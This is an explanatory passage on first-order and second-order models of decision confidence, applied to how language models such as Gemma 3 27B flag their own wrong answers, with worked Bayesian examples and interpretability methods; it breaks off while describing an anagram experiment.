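# First-order and second-order models of confidence, and how language models detect their own errors

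## What are confidence and error detection, and how are they measured in a language model?

Confidence is a decision-maker's estimate of how likely its choice is to be correct. First-order and second-order models are two accounts of where that estimate comes from. In a first-order model, one internal signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it. In a second-order model, confidence comes from another signal that is only partly related to the one that determined the answer, so the two can conflict. Fleming and Daw worked out this distinction mathematically for human decisions in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (2017). In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind applied it to large language models, which sometimes flag their own wrong answers.

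Suppose such a model receives the trivia question "What is the name for a hare's nest?" and answers "burrow". The right answer is "form". A second prompt then shows the model the question and its answer and asks for one letter, Y if the answer is correct and N if it is not. The model outputs N, although it received no feedback on its answer, looked nothing up, and has the same parameters as before.

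The exchange is invented, but *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Google's model Gemma 3 27B, which got 1,764 of 7,223 trivia questions wrong and then rejected 540 of those wrong answers. The N might reflect weakness in the signal that selected "burrow". It might come from something new that the model computed once the answer was complete. Or it might have nothing to do with this answer, if the model simply outputs N now and then.

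### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Fleming and Daw define confidence as the probability that a response matches the true state of the world, given the internal signals available. This applies to the particular answer given, whereas P(IK), short for "probability that I know", estimates how reliably a model can answer a question, whatever it answered this time. Kumaran and colleagues estimate P(IK) by randomly sampling 20 answers to the same question and calculating the share that are right. For example, a model might name a hare's nest correctly in 15 of 20 samples, giving a P(IK) of 75%, but wrongly answer "burrow" this time.

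Error detection is judging, without outside feedback, that one's own answer is wrong. When there are only two possible answers, Fleming and Daw treat it as confidence below one half, which means the decision-maker now considers the other answer more likely to be correct.

Confidence can be assessed for both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. If it is good, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the example of a person who answers 60% of general-knowledge questions correctly, rates every right answer 90% likely to be right, and rates every wrong answer 80% likely to be right. Her calibration is poor because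 her average confidence is 86%, far above her success rate. But her discrimination is perfect, since her ratings completely separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Someone with the same success rate who said "60%" every time would have perfect overall calibration but no discrimination.

The usual score for discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The person with the 90% and 80% ratings scores 1.0, and the person who always says 60% scores 0.5, the same as guessing. For calibration, the papers on language models mostly report the expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better. It is calculated by sorting the answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and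 accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

Discrimination also differs from error detection. The person who is 90% confident in her correct answers and 80% confident in her mistakes separates the two perfectly, but she doesn't detect the mistakes, because she rates each one as more likely right than wrong.

### How a language model produces an answer

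A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Under greedy decoding, the program appends the most probable token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. This procedure involves no chance. As Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) note in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, identical inputs give identical logits, whereas a person who sees the same picture twice forms a slightly different impression each time. If a greedily decoded model answers "burrow" and then outputs N, the cause is therefore the change in the text it received.

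The most direct record of how strongly the model favoured its answer is the token log-probability. For an answer of n tokens, researchers usually take the average:

mean log-probability = (1/n) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token n)]

where each p is the probability the model gave that token in light of everything before it. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 scores (−0.11 − 0.51)/2 = −0.31, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.73 per token. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. The number still measures preference for a string of words. A widespread misconception can score high, and a correct answer can score low because several phrasings of it share the probability between them.

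An alternative measure is verbal confidence, where the prompt asks the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. In the error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues offered ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a band of probabilities. For Gemma, the two measures distinguished right from wrong answers about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.76 for log-probability and 0.74 for verbal confidence, but verbal confidence was better calibrated (an ECE of 0.13 against 0.20). The two measures could still carry different information despite their similar AUROCs, since they could be accurate on different questions.

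Unlike these two measures, much of the later evidence comes from inside the model's computation. At each token position, the model holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which has 5,376 entries in Gemma 3 27B. That model has 62 layers, which run in sequence, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. The values at a given position and layer are called activations. Part of each layer, the attention mechanism, brings in information from earlier positions. At the last position before the answer, the list at the final layer is multiplied by a fixed matrix to give the logits for the answer's first token. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) makes use of this.

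The last answer token (LAT) is the final token of the answer, and the post-answer newline (PANL) is the line break directly after it. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, activations at the PANL can depend on the whole question and answer but not on the instruction to verify, which comes later. If those activations contain information about whether "burrow" is wrong, the instruction cannot have prompted it.

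### Scoring yes-or-no verdicts

In verification, the model is shown an answer and responds Y or N, with four possible outcomes. Gemma's results on the trivia questions are as follows.

| | Model outputs Y | Model outputs N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | Hit: about 5,380 | Miss: about 80 | 5,459 |
| Answer wrong | False alarm: 1,224 | Correct rejection: 540 | 1,764 |

The bottom row follows from counts that Kumaran and colleagues report. They state that Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers. The split of the top row is a reconstruction that uses 98.5%, a rate that reproduces their other statistics. The labels treat Y as the positive response, so a detected error is a correct rejection, and a false alarm is an error that the model endorses. By these counts, Gemma endorsed 69% of its errors (68% in the paper's summary, which covers slightly fewer trials).

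Signal detection theory, the standard psychological treatment of such tables, splits the result into two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, measures the lean towards one verdict whatever the answer. Both use a function z that converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1:

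d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 2.17 − 0.51 ≈ 1.67

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] ≈ −1.34

A model that output N at random would reject right and wrong answers equally often and have a d′ of zero. Gemma rejected 31% of its wrong answers and about 1.5% of its right ones, so its N responses were not random. The strongly negative criterion means that it leaned heavily towards Y. Its endorsement of the other 69% of its errors therefore doesn't show that it had little information about whether its answers were right. The theory predicts that, with the same sensitivity and no lean either way, Gemma would catch about 80% of its errors but also reject about 20% of its right answers.

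That prediction depends on the assumption that the internal evidence for right answers and for wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau warn that this assumption generally fails when the two groups are one's own correct and incorrect responses, and that d′ then changes with the response bias it is meant to exclude. So a d′ of 1.67 is solid evidence of some discrimination, but a modest difference in d′ between two conditions with very different criteria is weak evidence that discrimination differs.

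AUROC avoids the assumption because it uses only the ranking of cases. But it always needs a target, and studies of error detection use either whether the answer is right or whether the model will output Y. If the model's verdicts are poor, a signal could predict them almost perfectly and still predict poorly whether the answers are right.

### Reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations at a given position to predict some property, such as the coming verdict, and then test on held-out examples. If the probe predicts well, the information is present at that position in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. In their work on verbal confidence, Kumaran and colleagues could decode confidence from positions where intervening changed nothing. A probe may also respond to something correlated with the property,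 such as the length of the answer.

Activation steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations influences its output. Researchers take the difference between activations in, for example, high-confidence and low-confidence cases, add it to the model's activations during a new run, and check whether the output changes. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) use steering to test whether a direction that correlates with stated confidence also affects it, scaling the added vector to the usual size of activations in that layer. If stated confidence rises, then moving activations along that direction can raise it, but this doesn't show that the model relies on the direction without steering. A strong enough push may also produce activations that never arise naturally.

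Activation patching tests whether a position holds enough information to produce a behaviour. In the error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the tokens of the answer with averages from other trials, which left the model unable to judge the answer. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer. If the model judges correctly again, that position was sufficient in the damaged run. But the method restores everything the position held, which may include the identity of the answer as well as any assessment of it.

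Mean ablation instead tests whether the activations at a position are necessary for a behaviour. Researchers replace those activations with an average over many trials, leave the rest of the model intact, and check whether the behaviour gets worse. If it does, that implies something at that position mattered. A result of no change is harder to interpret, because the position may be unused or another position may hold a copy of the same information.

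### What "second-order" refers to

Fleming and Daw call a confidence computation second-order when it evaluates one's own decision, and they compare it to judging how well another person has performed. Its output is a single probability, the chance that the decision is right. This differs from what philosophers and statisticians call "second-order probability", which is a probability about a probability, as when someone puts the chance of rain at 60% but allows that the true figure might be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

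Psychologists also use "second-order" more loosely. In *Metacognition in human decision-making*, Yeung and Summerfield (2012) call the choice first-order and any estimate of confidence in it second-order, and ask whether both depend on the same information. Every report of confidence is second-order in this sense, whereas a second-order model also requires that the confidence estimate and the choice depend on different information.

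### People who correct themselves

Research on error detection began with people. Rabbitt (1966) timed people making long series of quick choices among four or ten responses. They corrected their mistakes 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than they made equivalent correct responses. In Rabbitt's other experiments, which used a four-choice task, people corrected their errors accurately even without any sign that an error had occurred. They were faster and more accurate when they corrected an error by making the response they should have made than when they pressed one common button for every error. Apparently they knew which response was correct, not only that they had made an error.

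People correct their errors quickly, probably too quickly to have started the decision over. *Errors and Action Monitoring*, a review of this research, describes one experiment in which corrections took 179 milliseconds on average, compared with 382 for ordinary correct responses. Allowing for the time a muscle needs to move a thumb, the correction was under way about 110 milliseconds after the error.

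According to Yeung and Summerfield, Rabbitt's explanation was that people detect their errors because evidence keeps arriving after they respond. He compared this to a committee that announces its decision before all the votes are in, and he found that people caught fewer of their errors when the stimulus was shown more briefly. In the hare's nest example, no late evidence arrives from outside, because the question is complete and the log-probability of "burrow" is fixed before the check begins. Any later evidence could come only from further computation over the same words.

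## Why can a confidence signal taken from the answer not say that the answer is wrong?

Rabbitt's committee could discover that its decision was mistaken because some votes arrived after the announcement. If every vote arrives before the announcement, any judgement of the decision must rest on the votes that produced it. Fleming and Daw's first-order model describes a decision-maker in that position.

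### A floor of one half

Suppose that a person watches a field of moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right. The model writes the true direction, or world state, as d, which is −1 for left and +1 for right, with both equally likely. The person has no direct access to d. All she has is an internal impression of the motion, the decision signal X_act, which is a single number that varies around the true value in a bell curve:

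X_act ~ N(d, σ²)

A larger σ makes the impression noisier. She answers "right" if X_act is above zero and "left" if it is below. With σ = 1, noise puts X_act on the wrong side of zero on 16% of trials, so she is correct 84% of the time.

Her confidence is the probability that her answer matches d, given X_act. Because the two directions are equally likely in advance, Bayes' rule makes the odds of "right" over "left" equal to the ratio of the heights of the two bell curves at X_act:

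P(d = 1 | X_act) / P(d = −1 | X_act) = exp[−(X_act − 1)² / 2σ²] / exp[−(X_act + 1)² / 2σ²] = exp(2X_act / σ²)

Turning the odds into a probability gives 1/(1 + exp(−2X_act/σ²)) for "right". When she answers "left", her confidence is one minus that, which equals the same expression with the sign of X_act reversed. Since X_act is negative on exactly those trials, one formula covers both answers:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|X_act| / σ²))

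The distance |X_act| is never negative, so the exponential is never more than 1 and confidence never falls below 0.5.

Suppose the dots move left and σ = 1. If X_act is 0.05, she answers "right" with a confidence of about 0.52. If it is 1.5, she also answers "right", but with a confidence of about 0.95, which is higher than for most of her correct answers. That confidence is appropriate even though the answer is wrong, because about one in 20 impressions of 1.5 come from left-moving dots, and she can't tell that this is one of them.

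With σ = 1, her confidence averages 0.87 on right answers and 0.71 on wrong ones, so she has some discrimination but no error detection. She could adopt a stricter rule and report an error whenever her confidence is below 0.6. (Fleming and Daw note that people can move this threshold as incentives change.) That rule would flag 28% of her errors and only 6% of her right answers, but 55% of the flagged answers would still be right because she gives many more right answers than wrong ones. No other threshold would make a flagged answer more likely to be wrong than right, because every answer she gives has at least an even chance of being correct.

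A first-order signal can still help a model decide when to withhold an answer. Kumaran and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small model that accepts images, which of two noise patches had the higher contrast. They then showed the model its answer and told it to withhold the answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. The model withheld 87.7% of its answers. The answers it kept were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% overall, but those it withheld were still right 91.2% of the time. On 91.6% of trials, its decision matched that of a simple rule that withholds the answers with the smallest gap between the logits of the two options.

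The floor holds even without the bell curves, as long as the answer is the option that the signal makes more probable and confidence comes from that same signal. A bias towards one answer breaks the first condition. If the person says "right" only when X_act exceeds 0.5, then she says "left" at an impression of 0.3, although "right" has a probability of 0.65, and an accurate confidence in her answer would be 0.35. Qwen had such a bias in another visual task, judging which of two circles was larger. By the fitted curve, it would answer "below" only about 12.5% of the time when the circles were equal in size. Someone who knew this could infer from a logit gap slightly in favour of "above" that "below" was probably correct. So a first-order signal can expose errors caused by a constant bias, provided that the confidence calculation corrects for the bias and the process that chooses the answer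 does not.

### Why confidence can fall on errors anyway

In many experiments, average confidence on errors falls as the task gets easier. The first-order model produces the same decline without any awareness of having made a mistake, so the decline alone does not show that such awareness is growing.

To show this, Fleming and Daw let the strength of the stimulus, θ, vary between 0 and 1, so that X_act varies around d × θ. The person doesn't know θ on any given trial. With σ = 1 and θ = 0, the average distance of X_act from zero is 0.80 for both right and wrong answers. With θ = 1, it is 1.29 for right answers and only 0.53 for wrong ones, because noise rarely pushes X_act across zero when the stimulus is strong, and seldom pushes it far when it does. Confidence grows with that distance, so it rises with stimulus strength on right answers and falls on wrong ones. The two lines spread apart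 on a graph, so the result is called the X-pattern or folded X. Confidence still never drops below 0.5 on any trial.

Fleming and Daw's simulations produce the X-pattern in all three kinds of model: first-order, post-decisional and second-order. In the last two, confidence can fall below the floor, and it falls partly because the evaluative signal increasingly contradicts the answer. An experimenter who sees only stimuli, answers and ratings can't tell from the pattern alone which cause produced it. Access to the internal signal would help. In the first-order model, confidence depends only on the distance |X_act|, so right and wrong answers at the same distance get the same confidence. In the other two models, their confidence can differ.

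Other comparisons also suggest that the pattern has little diagnostic value. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, seven rules for computing confidence, including one based on entropy and one on the Bayesian posterior, all predicted lower confidence on easy errors than on hard ones. The human participants' average confidence rating was also lower on easy errors, but only slightly (2.68, compared with 2.74 on hard errors).

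The absence of the pattern is no more decisive. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, simulated an observer who also receives evidence about how hard each trial is. Their example is a driver in heavy rain, who can see both the colour of a traffic light and how much the rain obscures it. When the evidence about difficulty was precise, confidence rose with stimulus strength on errors as well as on right answers, and when it was very noisy, the usual X-pattern returned. If θ is known exactly, the earlier formula becomes

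confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2θ|X_act| / σ²))

At θ = 0 the person knows that she is guessing, so her confidence is exactly 0.5, its minimum. Knowing the difficulty changes her confidence but can't lower it below 0.5, because difficulty favours neither answer. In a two-choice task, a second source of information that concerns only how hard the question is therefore can't show that the other answer is better.

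Both outcomes occur in language models. Since identical images give identical logits, Kumaran and colleagues generated many images with the same contrast difference but different random noise, which made the logit gap vary as a person's impression would. In Qwen, the gap grew with the contrast difference on right answers and shrank on wrong ones. They found the same pattern when Qwen compared the populations of two cities from memory, and in nearly every visual task they gave to three other models. But when Qwen and Google's Gemini Flash 3 answered questions about blurred scenes of objects, the gap on errors stayed flat or grew as the image became sharper. They do not consider this a failure of the first-order model, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, and nobody knows how it maps onto the decision signal.

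Stated confidence follows the X-pattern even less cleanly. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* reports that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, showed a distorted version of the pattern that changed with the question format. The human participants also deviated from it, becoming more confident in their errors on the easiest quarter of the questions.

A first-order signal should produce the X-pattern seen in Qwen's logits. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern does not show whether the model also has a second signal.

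### Two senses of error detection

A language model using greedy decoding is in much the same position as the person watching the dots. The logits correspond to X_act, and the probability of the chosen token is a natural measure of confidence. If the model puts all its probability on two letters, the chosen letter has a probability of at least 0.5. More generally, Kumaran and colleagues conclude in the error-detection study that confidence under greedy decoding is "by definition maximal for the chosen answer, leaving no basis for error detection".

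With more than two options, the most probable answer can still be more likely wrong than right. Suppose a model gives three candidate answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and these match how often such answers are right. Greedy decoding returns the first answer, which has a 55% chance of being wrong. In general, the probability of the most probable of k options can be as low as 1/k. This minimum is one third for three options and close to zero for an open trivia question, which has thousands of conceivable answers.

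"Detecting an error" can therefore mean two things. A system can judge that its answer is more likely wrong than right (the absolute sense), or that some other answer is more likely to be right than the one it gave (the comparative sense). These are equivalent when there are only two options, because the two probabilities sum to 1, but they can differ when there are three. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 and the system gives the first answer, that answer is more likely wrong than right, but neither alternative is more likely to be right than it is.

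A first-order signal allows absolute error detection whenever the best option has a probability below one half. It rules out comparative error detection for any number of options, because greedy decoding would have returned any answer that ranked higher. The threshold of one half that Fleming and Daw use for two choices follows from the comparative sense. Their argument extends to more options, but the threshold doesn't, because the best option can then have a probability below one half.

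Comparative detection depends only on the order of the options, while absolute detection also depends on the values of their probabilities. Making all the probabilities more or less extreme therefore doesn't affect comparative detection, but it can affect absolute detection. For example, an overconfident model might assign a probability of 0.8 to answers that are right 45% of the time. Its log-probabilities would need recalibrating before they indicated that such an answer was probably wrong.

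With several options, which number should count as confidence is also less obvious. The Bayesian definition uses the probability of the chosen option, but *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* finds that people's ratings depart from it. Another possible measure is the best option's lead over the runner-up, which is 0.10 in the example. That lead can fall to zero but can't become negative, so it too can indicate doubt about the answer but not that another option is better.

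The distinction matters for the N verdicts that Gemma gave to some of its own answers. Gemma was asked whether each answer was correct in the absolute sense, so a first-order system could in principle respond N whenever its best answer was weak enough. Of Gemma's roughly 620 N verdicts, 540 (about 87%) were for wrong answers. An unbiased first-order system couldn't be expected to do that in a two-choice task, since at least half of the answers it rejected should be right. It could do so with open trivia questions if the rejected answers had probabilities of around 0.13. We therefore can't tell from the definition of greedy decoding whether Gemma's verdicts are first-order, because that depends on whether the log-probabilities predict them.

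Kumaran and colleagues also describe second-order evaluation as a shift after which the chosen answer is no longer the most probable one. This is comparative error detection, and the argument holds for it. But their conclusion that a first-order system cannot judge its own output to be wrong is too strong for questions with more than two possible answers.

Even a change of answer doesn't require comparative detection. In the Gemma experiment, the prompt for a second attempt shows the model both its first answer and its own verdict. A first-order system could treat an N as ruling out the first answer. The remaining probabilities, 0.35 and 0.20, would then rescale to 0.64 and 0.36, and the system would switch to the second option. But that option is right only 35% of the time, against 45% for the first answer. If the probabilities are accurate, a first-order system that revises this way will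 lose accuracy on average. A gain in accuracy would mean either that the probabilities were inaccurate or that the revision used other information.

### When the answer given is not the top-ranked one

The case against comparative detection assumes that the system gave the answer that its own signal ranks highest. This assumption can fail for free-text answers, even if the model has no information beyond its output probabilities.

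One reason is that greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, not the most probable complete answer. Suppose a model is asked for the name of a hare's nest and gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.55 as the first word and "form" a probability of 0.45. Greedy decoding picks "rabbit". If the most probable continuation is then "hole", at 0.4, the model answers "rabbit hole", which has a total probability of 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22. The answer "form", if it ends there, keeps its probability of 0.45. The same probabilities that led to "rabbit hole" thus make "form" about twice as probable. Greedy decoding doesn't reveal this because it never follows the other branch, but comparing the total probabilities of both answers would. Comparing their mean log-probabilities per token would reverse the order, since the mean is −0.76 for "rabbit hole" and −0.80 for "form".

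Differences in wording cause a similar problem. A model might give "burrow" a probability of 0.35, "form" 0.30, "a form" 0.15 and "the form" 0.10. The most probable string is "burrow", but the three versions of the correct answer, "form", add up to 0.55. A system could choose the correct answer without new information if it recognised that the three strings mean the same thing and added their probabilities, which greedy decoding doesn't do.

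Sampling removes the guarantee altogether. At a temperature of 1, the program draws each token at random according to its probability. With single-token answers at 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, it returns something other than the top answer 55% of the time. A first-order system could detect many of these slips in the comparative sense by checking whether another answer had a higher probability than the one it drew.

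Kumaran and colleagues avoid the sampling problem by using greedy decoding for every answer they ask the model to verify, and they sample only to estimate P(IK). Choosing the best next token at each step can still miss the best complete answer, but this is less likely because their trivia answers are typically one to three tokens long. The wording of these answers can also vary, which matters much less in their second task, MNLI, where the model labels the relation between two statements as entailment, contradiction or neutral. There, a first-order signal could still indicate that an answer is probably wrong, but it would give no basis for preferring one of the other two labels.

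## How can a second, partly independent signal detect an error?

A decision-maker can find that the other answer is better only if it has evidence that played no part in the choice. This evidence arrives after the answer in the post-decisional model, but in the second-order model it can be available from the start, in a signal that runs alongside the one used to choose the answer. Confidence can fall below one half in both models, but the models differ on whether the answer itself should affect confidence.

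### Evidence that arrives after the choice

Suppose the person watching the dots keeps receiving evidence after she answers. Her answer depends on the sign of X_act, as before, but her confidence depends on a total:

X_conf = X_act + X_new

Fleming and Daw treat X_new as a second impression of the same motion, equally noisy and independent of the first. The total then has a mean of 2d and a variance of 2σ², so Bayes' rule gives these odds of "right" over "left":

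exp[−(X_conf − 2)² / 4σ²] / exp[−(X_conf + 2)² / 4σ²] = exp(2X_conf / σ²)

Let σ = 1. If X_act is 0.5, she answers "right" with confidence 0.73. If X_new is then −1.2, the total is −0.7 and the odds of "right" fall to exp(−1.4), or about 0.25 to 1. Her confidence in "right" is now about 0.20, so she considers "left" the better answer.

With these settings, she would detect 67% of her errors and reject about 3% of her correct answers. About 80% of the answers she rejected would be wrong, whereas in the first-order model that share could never exceed half. If she switched her answer whenever her confidence fell below half, her accuracy would rise from 84% to 92%.

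In this model, she forgets nothing, so X_conf contains everything useful in X_act. Her answer depends only on X_act and therefore adds no information. But if she forgets part of her first impression before she rates her confidence, her answer preserves some of the lost information. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon (2007) in which people first chose between two directions of motion and then estimated the direction more precisely. Their estimates were biased towards the choice they had made, as they would be if they treated that choice as evidence.

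### Judging one's own answer like another person's

The second-order model is easiest to follow with two people. An actor watches the dots and answers. A second person watches the same dots, hears the answer, and says how likely it is to be correct. She can't see the actor's impression, X_act, but she has an impression of her own, X_conf. Fleming and Daw propose that a single person evaluates her own answers in the same way. They draw the two signals from a joint bell curve, a bivariate Gaussian, in which both have a mean of d:

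(X_act, X_conf) ~ N((d, d), Σ)

Σ = [ σ_act², ρσ_actσ_conf ; ρσ_actσ_conf, σ_conf² ]

The noise levels σ_act and σ_conf can differ. The correlation ρ measures how much noise the two signals share. A random flicker in the display would push both signals in the same direction, while noise in neurons that carry only one of the signals would not affect the other.

Confidence in an answer a is the probability that d = a, given X_conf and the fact that she gave that answer. By Bayes' rule:

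P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d)

The first factor is what the evaluative signal indicates about the dots. The second is how likely she was to give this answer if the dots really moved in direction d. To calculate it, she has to infer what X_act probably was. For given values of X_conf and d, X_act follows a bell curve with

mean = k × X_conf + (1 − k) × d, where k = ρσ_act / σ_conf

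variance = σ_act² × (1 − ρ²)

The part of this curve below zero is the probability that she would answer "left".

Let σ_act = σ_conf = 1 and ρ = 0.6, so k is 0.6 and the standard deviation of the curve is 0.8. She has answered "left", but X_conf is +1, which favours "right". The calculation for each direction is as follows.

| | If the dots move left | If the dots move right |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this direction from X_conf alone | 0.12 | 0.88 |
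| Expected value of X_act | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Probability that she would answer "left" | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Product of the two probabilities | 0.048 | 0.093 |

Her confidence in "left" is 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.093), or about 0.34, so she detects a probable error. X_conf alone would give "left" a probability of only 0.12, but her choice is also evidence that "left" is correct, which makes her less sure of the error.

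If X_conf is 0, the evaluative signal favours neither direction. The expected value of X_act is then −0.4 for left-moving dots and +0.4 for right-moving dots, so the probability of answering "left" is 0.69 if the dots move left and 0.31 if they move right. Her confidence in "left" is therefore about 0.69, whereas a first-order model gives 0.5 when its signal is zero. Hers is higher because she knows that her answers are usually right. For the same reason, her confidence in "left" stays above 0.5 when X_conf is slightly positive. With these settings, it falls below 0.5 only when X_conf exceeds about 0.54.

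### When the second signal helps

The share of errors she detects depends on how noisy the evaluative signal is and how much noise it shares with the decision signal. The next table gives this share for σ_act = 1, where her accuracy is always 84%. An error counts as detected if her confidence in the wrong decision is below one half.

| Noise in the evaluative signal | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
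| σ_conf = 0.5 | 94% | 92% | 95% |
| σ_conf = 1 | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| σ_conf = 2 | 12% | 0% | 0% |

When σ_conf is 0.5, the evaluative signal alone would give the right answer 98% of the time, so she catches most errors whatever the correlation. When the two signals are equally noisy, the correlation matters a great deal. They have the same mean and spread, and as ρ approaches 1 their noise also becomes the same on every trial, so the two signals become identical. X_conf then always has the sign that produced the answer, and she can no longer detect errors. Fleming and Daw note that their model reduces to the first-order one at this point, which requires equal noise as well as perfect correlation.

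The zeros in the last row show that an evaluative signal can be separate from the decision signal and still detect no errors. Suppose that X_conf is only a noisy copy of X_act, as when one part of the brain imperfectly reads the decision signal from another. The copy then contains no information about the dots beyond what is already in X_act. If she answered "left", X_act was negative, and every negative value makes "left" more likely than "right", so her confidence can't fall below one half if she calculates it correctly. A noisy copy has a correlation of σ_act/σ_conf with the original, which is 0.5 when σ_conf is 2. By ρ = 0.6, therefore, the evaluative signal no longer has any useful evidence of its own.

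Fleming and Daw list a noisy copy of the decision signal as one way a second-order system could arise, and it meets their definition because the two signals differ. But detecting errors in a two-choice task also requires the evaluative signal to carry some evidence that the decision signal lacks. Someone with only a noisy copy could still report errors by checking whether its sign matched her answer, but at least half of the answers she rejected would be right, as in the first-order model.

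If the evaluative signal carries extra evidence, people can judge their answers more accurately than the evidence behind their choices would allow. Psychologists measure this with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal first-order observer would need to tell its own right and wrong answers apart as well as the person did. When the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, confidence uses all the evidence behind the choice and no other evidence. A lower ratio indicates that some of that evidence was lost before the confidence judgment, and a higher ratio indicates that the judgment drew on additional evidence.

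In simulations with ρ = 0.5, Fleming and Daw regularly obtained meta-d′/d′ ratios above 1 when the evaluative signal was less noisy than the decision signal, and simulations with higher ratios also detected more errors. They also found many ratios above 1 in data pooled from several experiments. Maniscalco and Lau, who devised the measure, suggested that such ratios might come from estimation error or from criteria that shift between trials. There is also reason to doubt the measure itself, because when Rausch tested its underlying statistical model on 13 experiments in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Static Models of Perceptual Confidence*, at least one alternative fitted better in every one. A ratio above 1 is therefore weak evidence for a second signal unless the person has also been shown to detect errors.

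### Wrong beliefs about one's own reliability

To calculate her confidence, the person needs values for σ_act, σ_conf and ρ. So far she has known the true values, but using mistaken ones makes her miscalibrated. Suppose σ_act is 1 but she believes it is 0.5, and everything else is as in the worked example. When X_conf is 0, her confidence in her answer is 0.96, but such answers are right only 69% of the time. She is overconfident because she thinks her choices are more reliable than they are.

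A mistaken belief about ρ has a similar effect when the signals agree. If X_conf is +1 and she answers "right", her confidence should be 0.92. If she wrongly believes the two signals are independent, her confidence is 0.98, because she treats the noise they share as separate confirmation.

Fleming and Daw ran simulations in which the true values were 1.5 for σ_act, 1 for σ_conf and 0.6 for ρ, and varied only what the simulated person believed these values to be. Small changes in these beliefs produced many of the patterns of overconfidence and underconfidence seen in experiments. In their account, the true parameters determine how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones, and beliefs about the parameters produce systematic bias.

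### A rival two-signal model

Two correlated signals don't have to combine in this way. In 2012, Jang, Wallsten and Huber proposed the stochastic detection and retrieval model (SDRM) of confidence in memory, in which each item produces two samples of evidence. The first determines whether the person retrieves the item, and her confidence depends on where the second falls among a set of thresholds. She does not infer what the first sample was or calculate how likely it was to produce her answer.

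In the SDRM, a higher correlation between the two samples improves metacognitive sensitivity, because high confidence then accompanies successful retrieval more often. In the second-order model, the person already knows her answer and uses the second signal to check it, so a higher correlation leaves her with less independent evidence and lowers sensitivity. Fleming and Daw suggest testing these opposite predictions experimentally. Such a test would have to change the correlation without changing the noise in either signal, because added noise also lowers sensitivity in the second-order model.

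### How choosing can change confidence

The post-decisional and second-order models both allow a person to detect errors, so error detection alone doesn't distinguish between them. They differ in whether making a choice gives the person new information. Fleming and Daw summarise the predictions as follows.

| | First-order | Post-decisional | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rises with stimulus strength on right answers and falls on errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
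| Error detection | No | Yes | Yes |
| The choice itself affects confidence | No | No | Yes |

In the worked example, when X_conf is +1 and the person hasn't yet answered, she gives "right" a probability of 0.88. That rises to 0.92 if she then answers "right" and falls to 0.66 if she answers "left". The evaluative signal hasn't changed, but she has learned something about X_act from her answer that X_conf did not contain.

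In the post-decisional model, X_conf already contains X_act, so the answer can't help her decide between the two directions. The formula for the expected value of X_act gives the same result. Halving the post-decisional total puts it on the same scale as X_act, with a noise level of σ/√2 and a correlation with X_act of 1/√2. This makes k equal to 1, so d drops out of the formula. For a given X_conf, the answer is then equally likely whichever way the dots move.

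Fleming and Daw derive two predictions from this. People who rate their confidence after choosing should separate right from wrong answers better than people who rate it beforehand, and their average confidence should be lower. The second prediction depends on the model's settings. If the two signals are equally noisy and the person's beliefs about them are accurate, her average confidence equals her accuracy both before and after she chooses. The first prediction is therefore the more useful test.

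While revising their paper, they learned that Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016) had already made this comparison in *But I Was So Sure!*. Volunteers had 20 seconds to work on an anagram, then saw a word for about a third of a second and had to say whether it was the solution. The false solutions were hard to reject because they shared almost all their letters with the true ones, as "senator" does with "toaster". One group answered and then rated their confidence on a four-point scale. A second group saw the word, rated their confidence in the answer they were about to give, and then answered. A third group rated their confidence before seeing the word.

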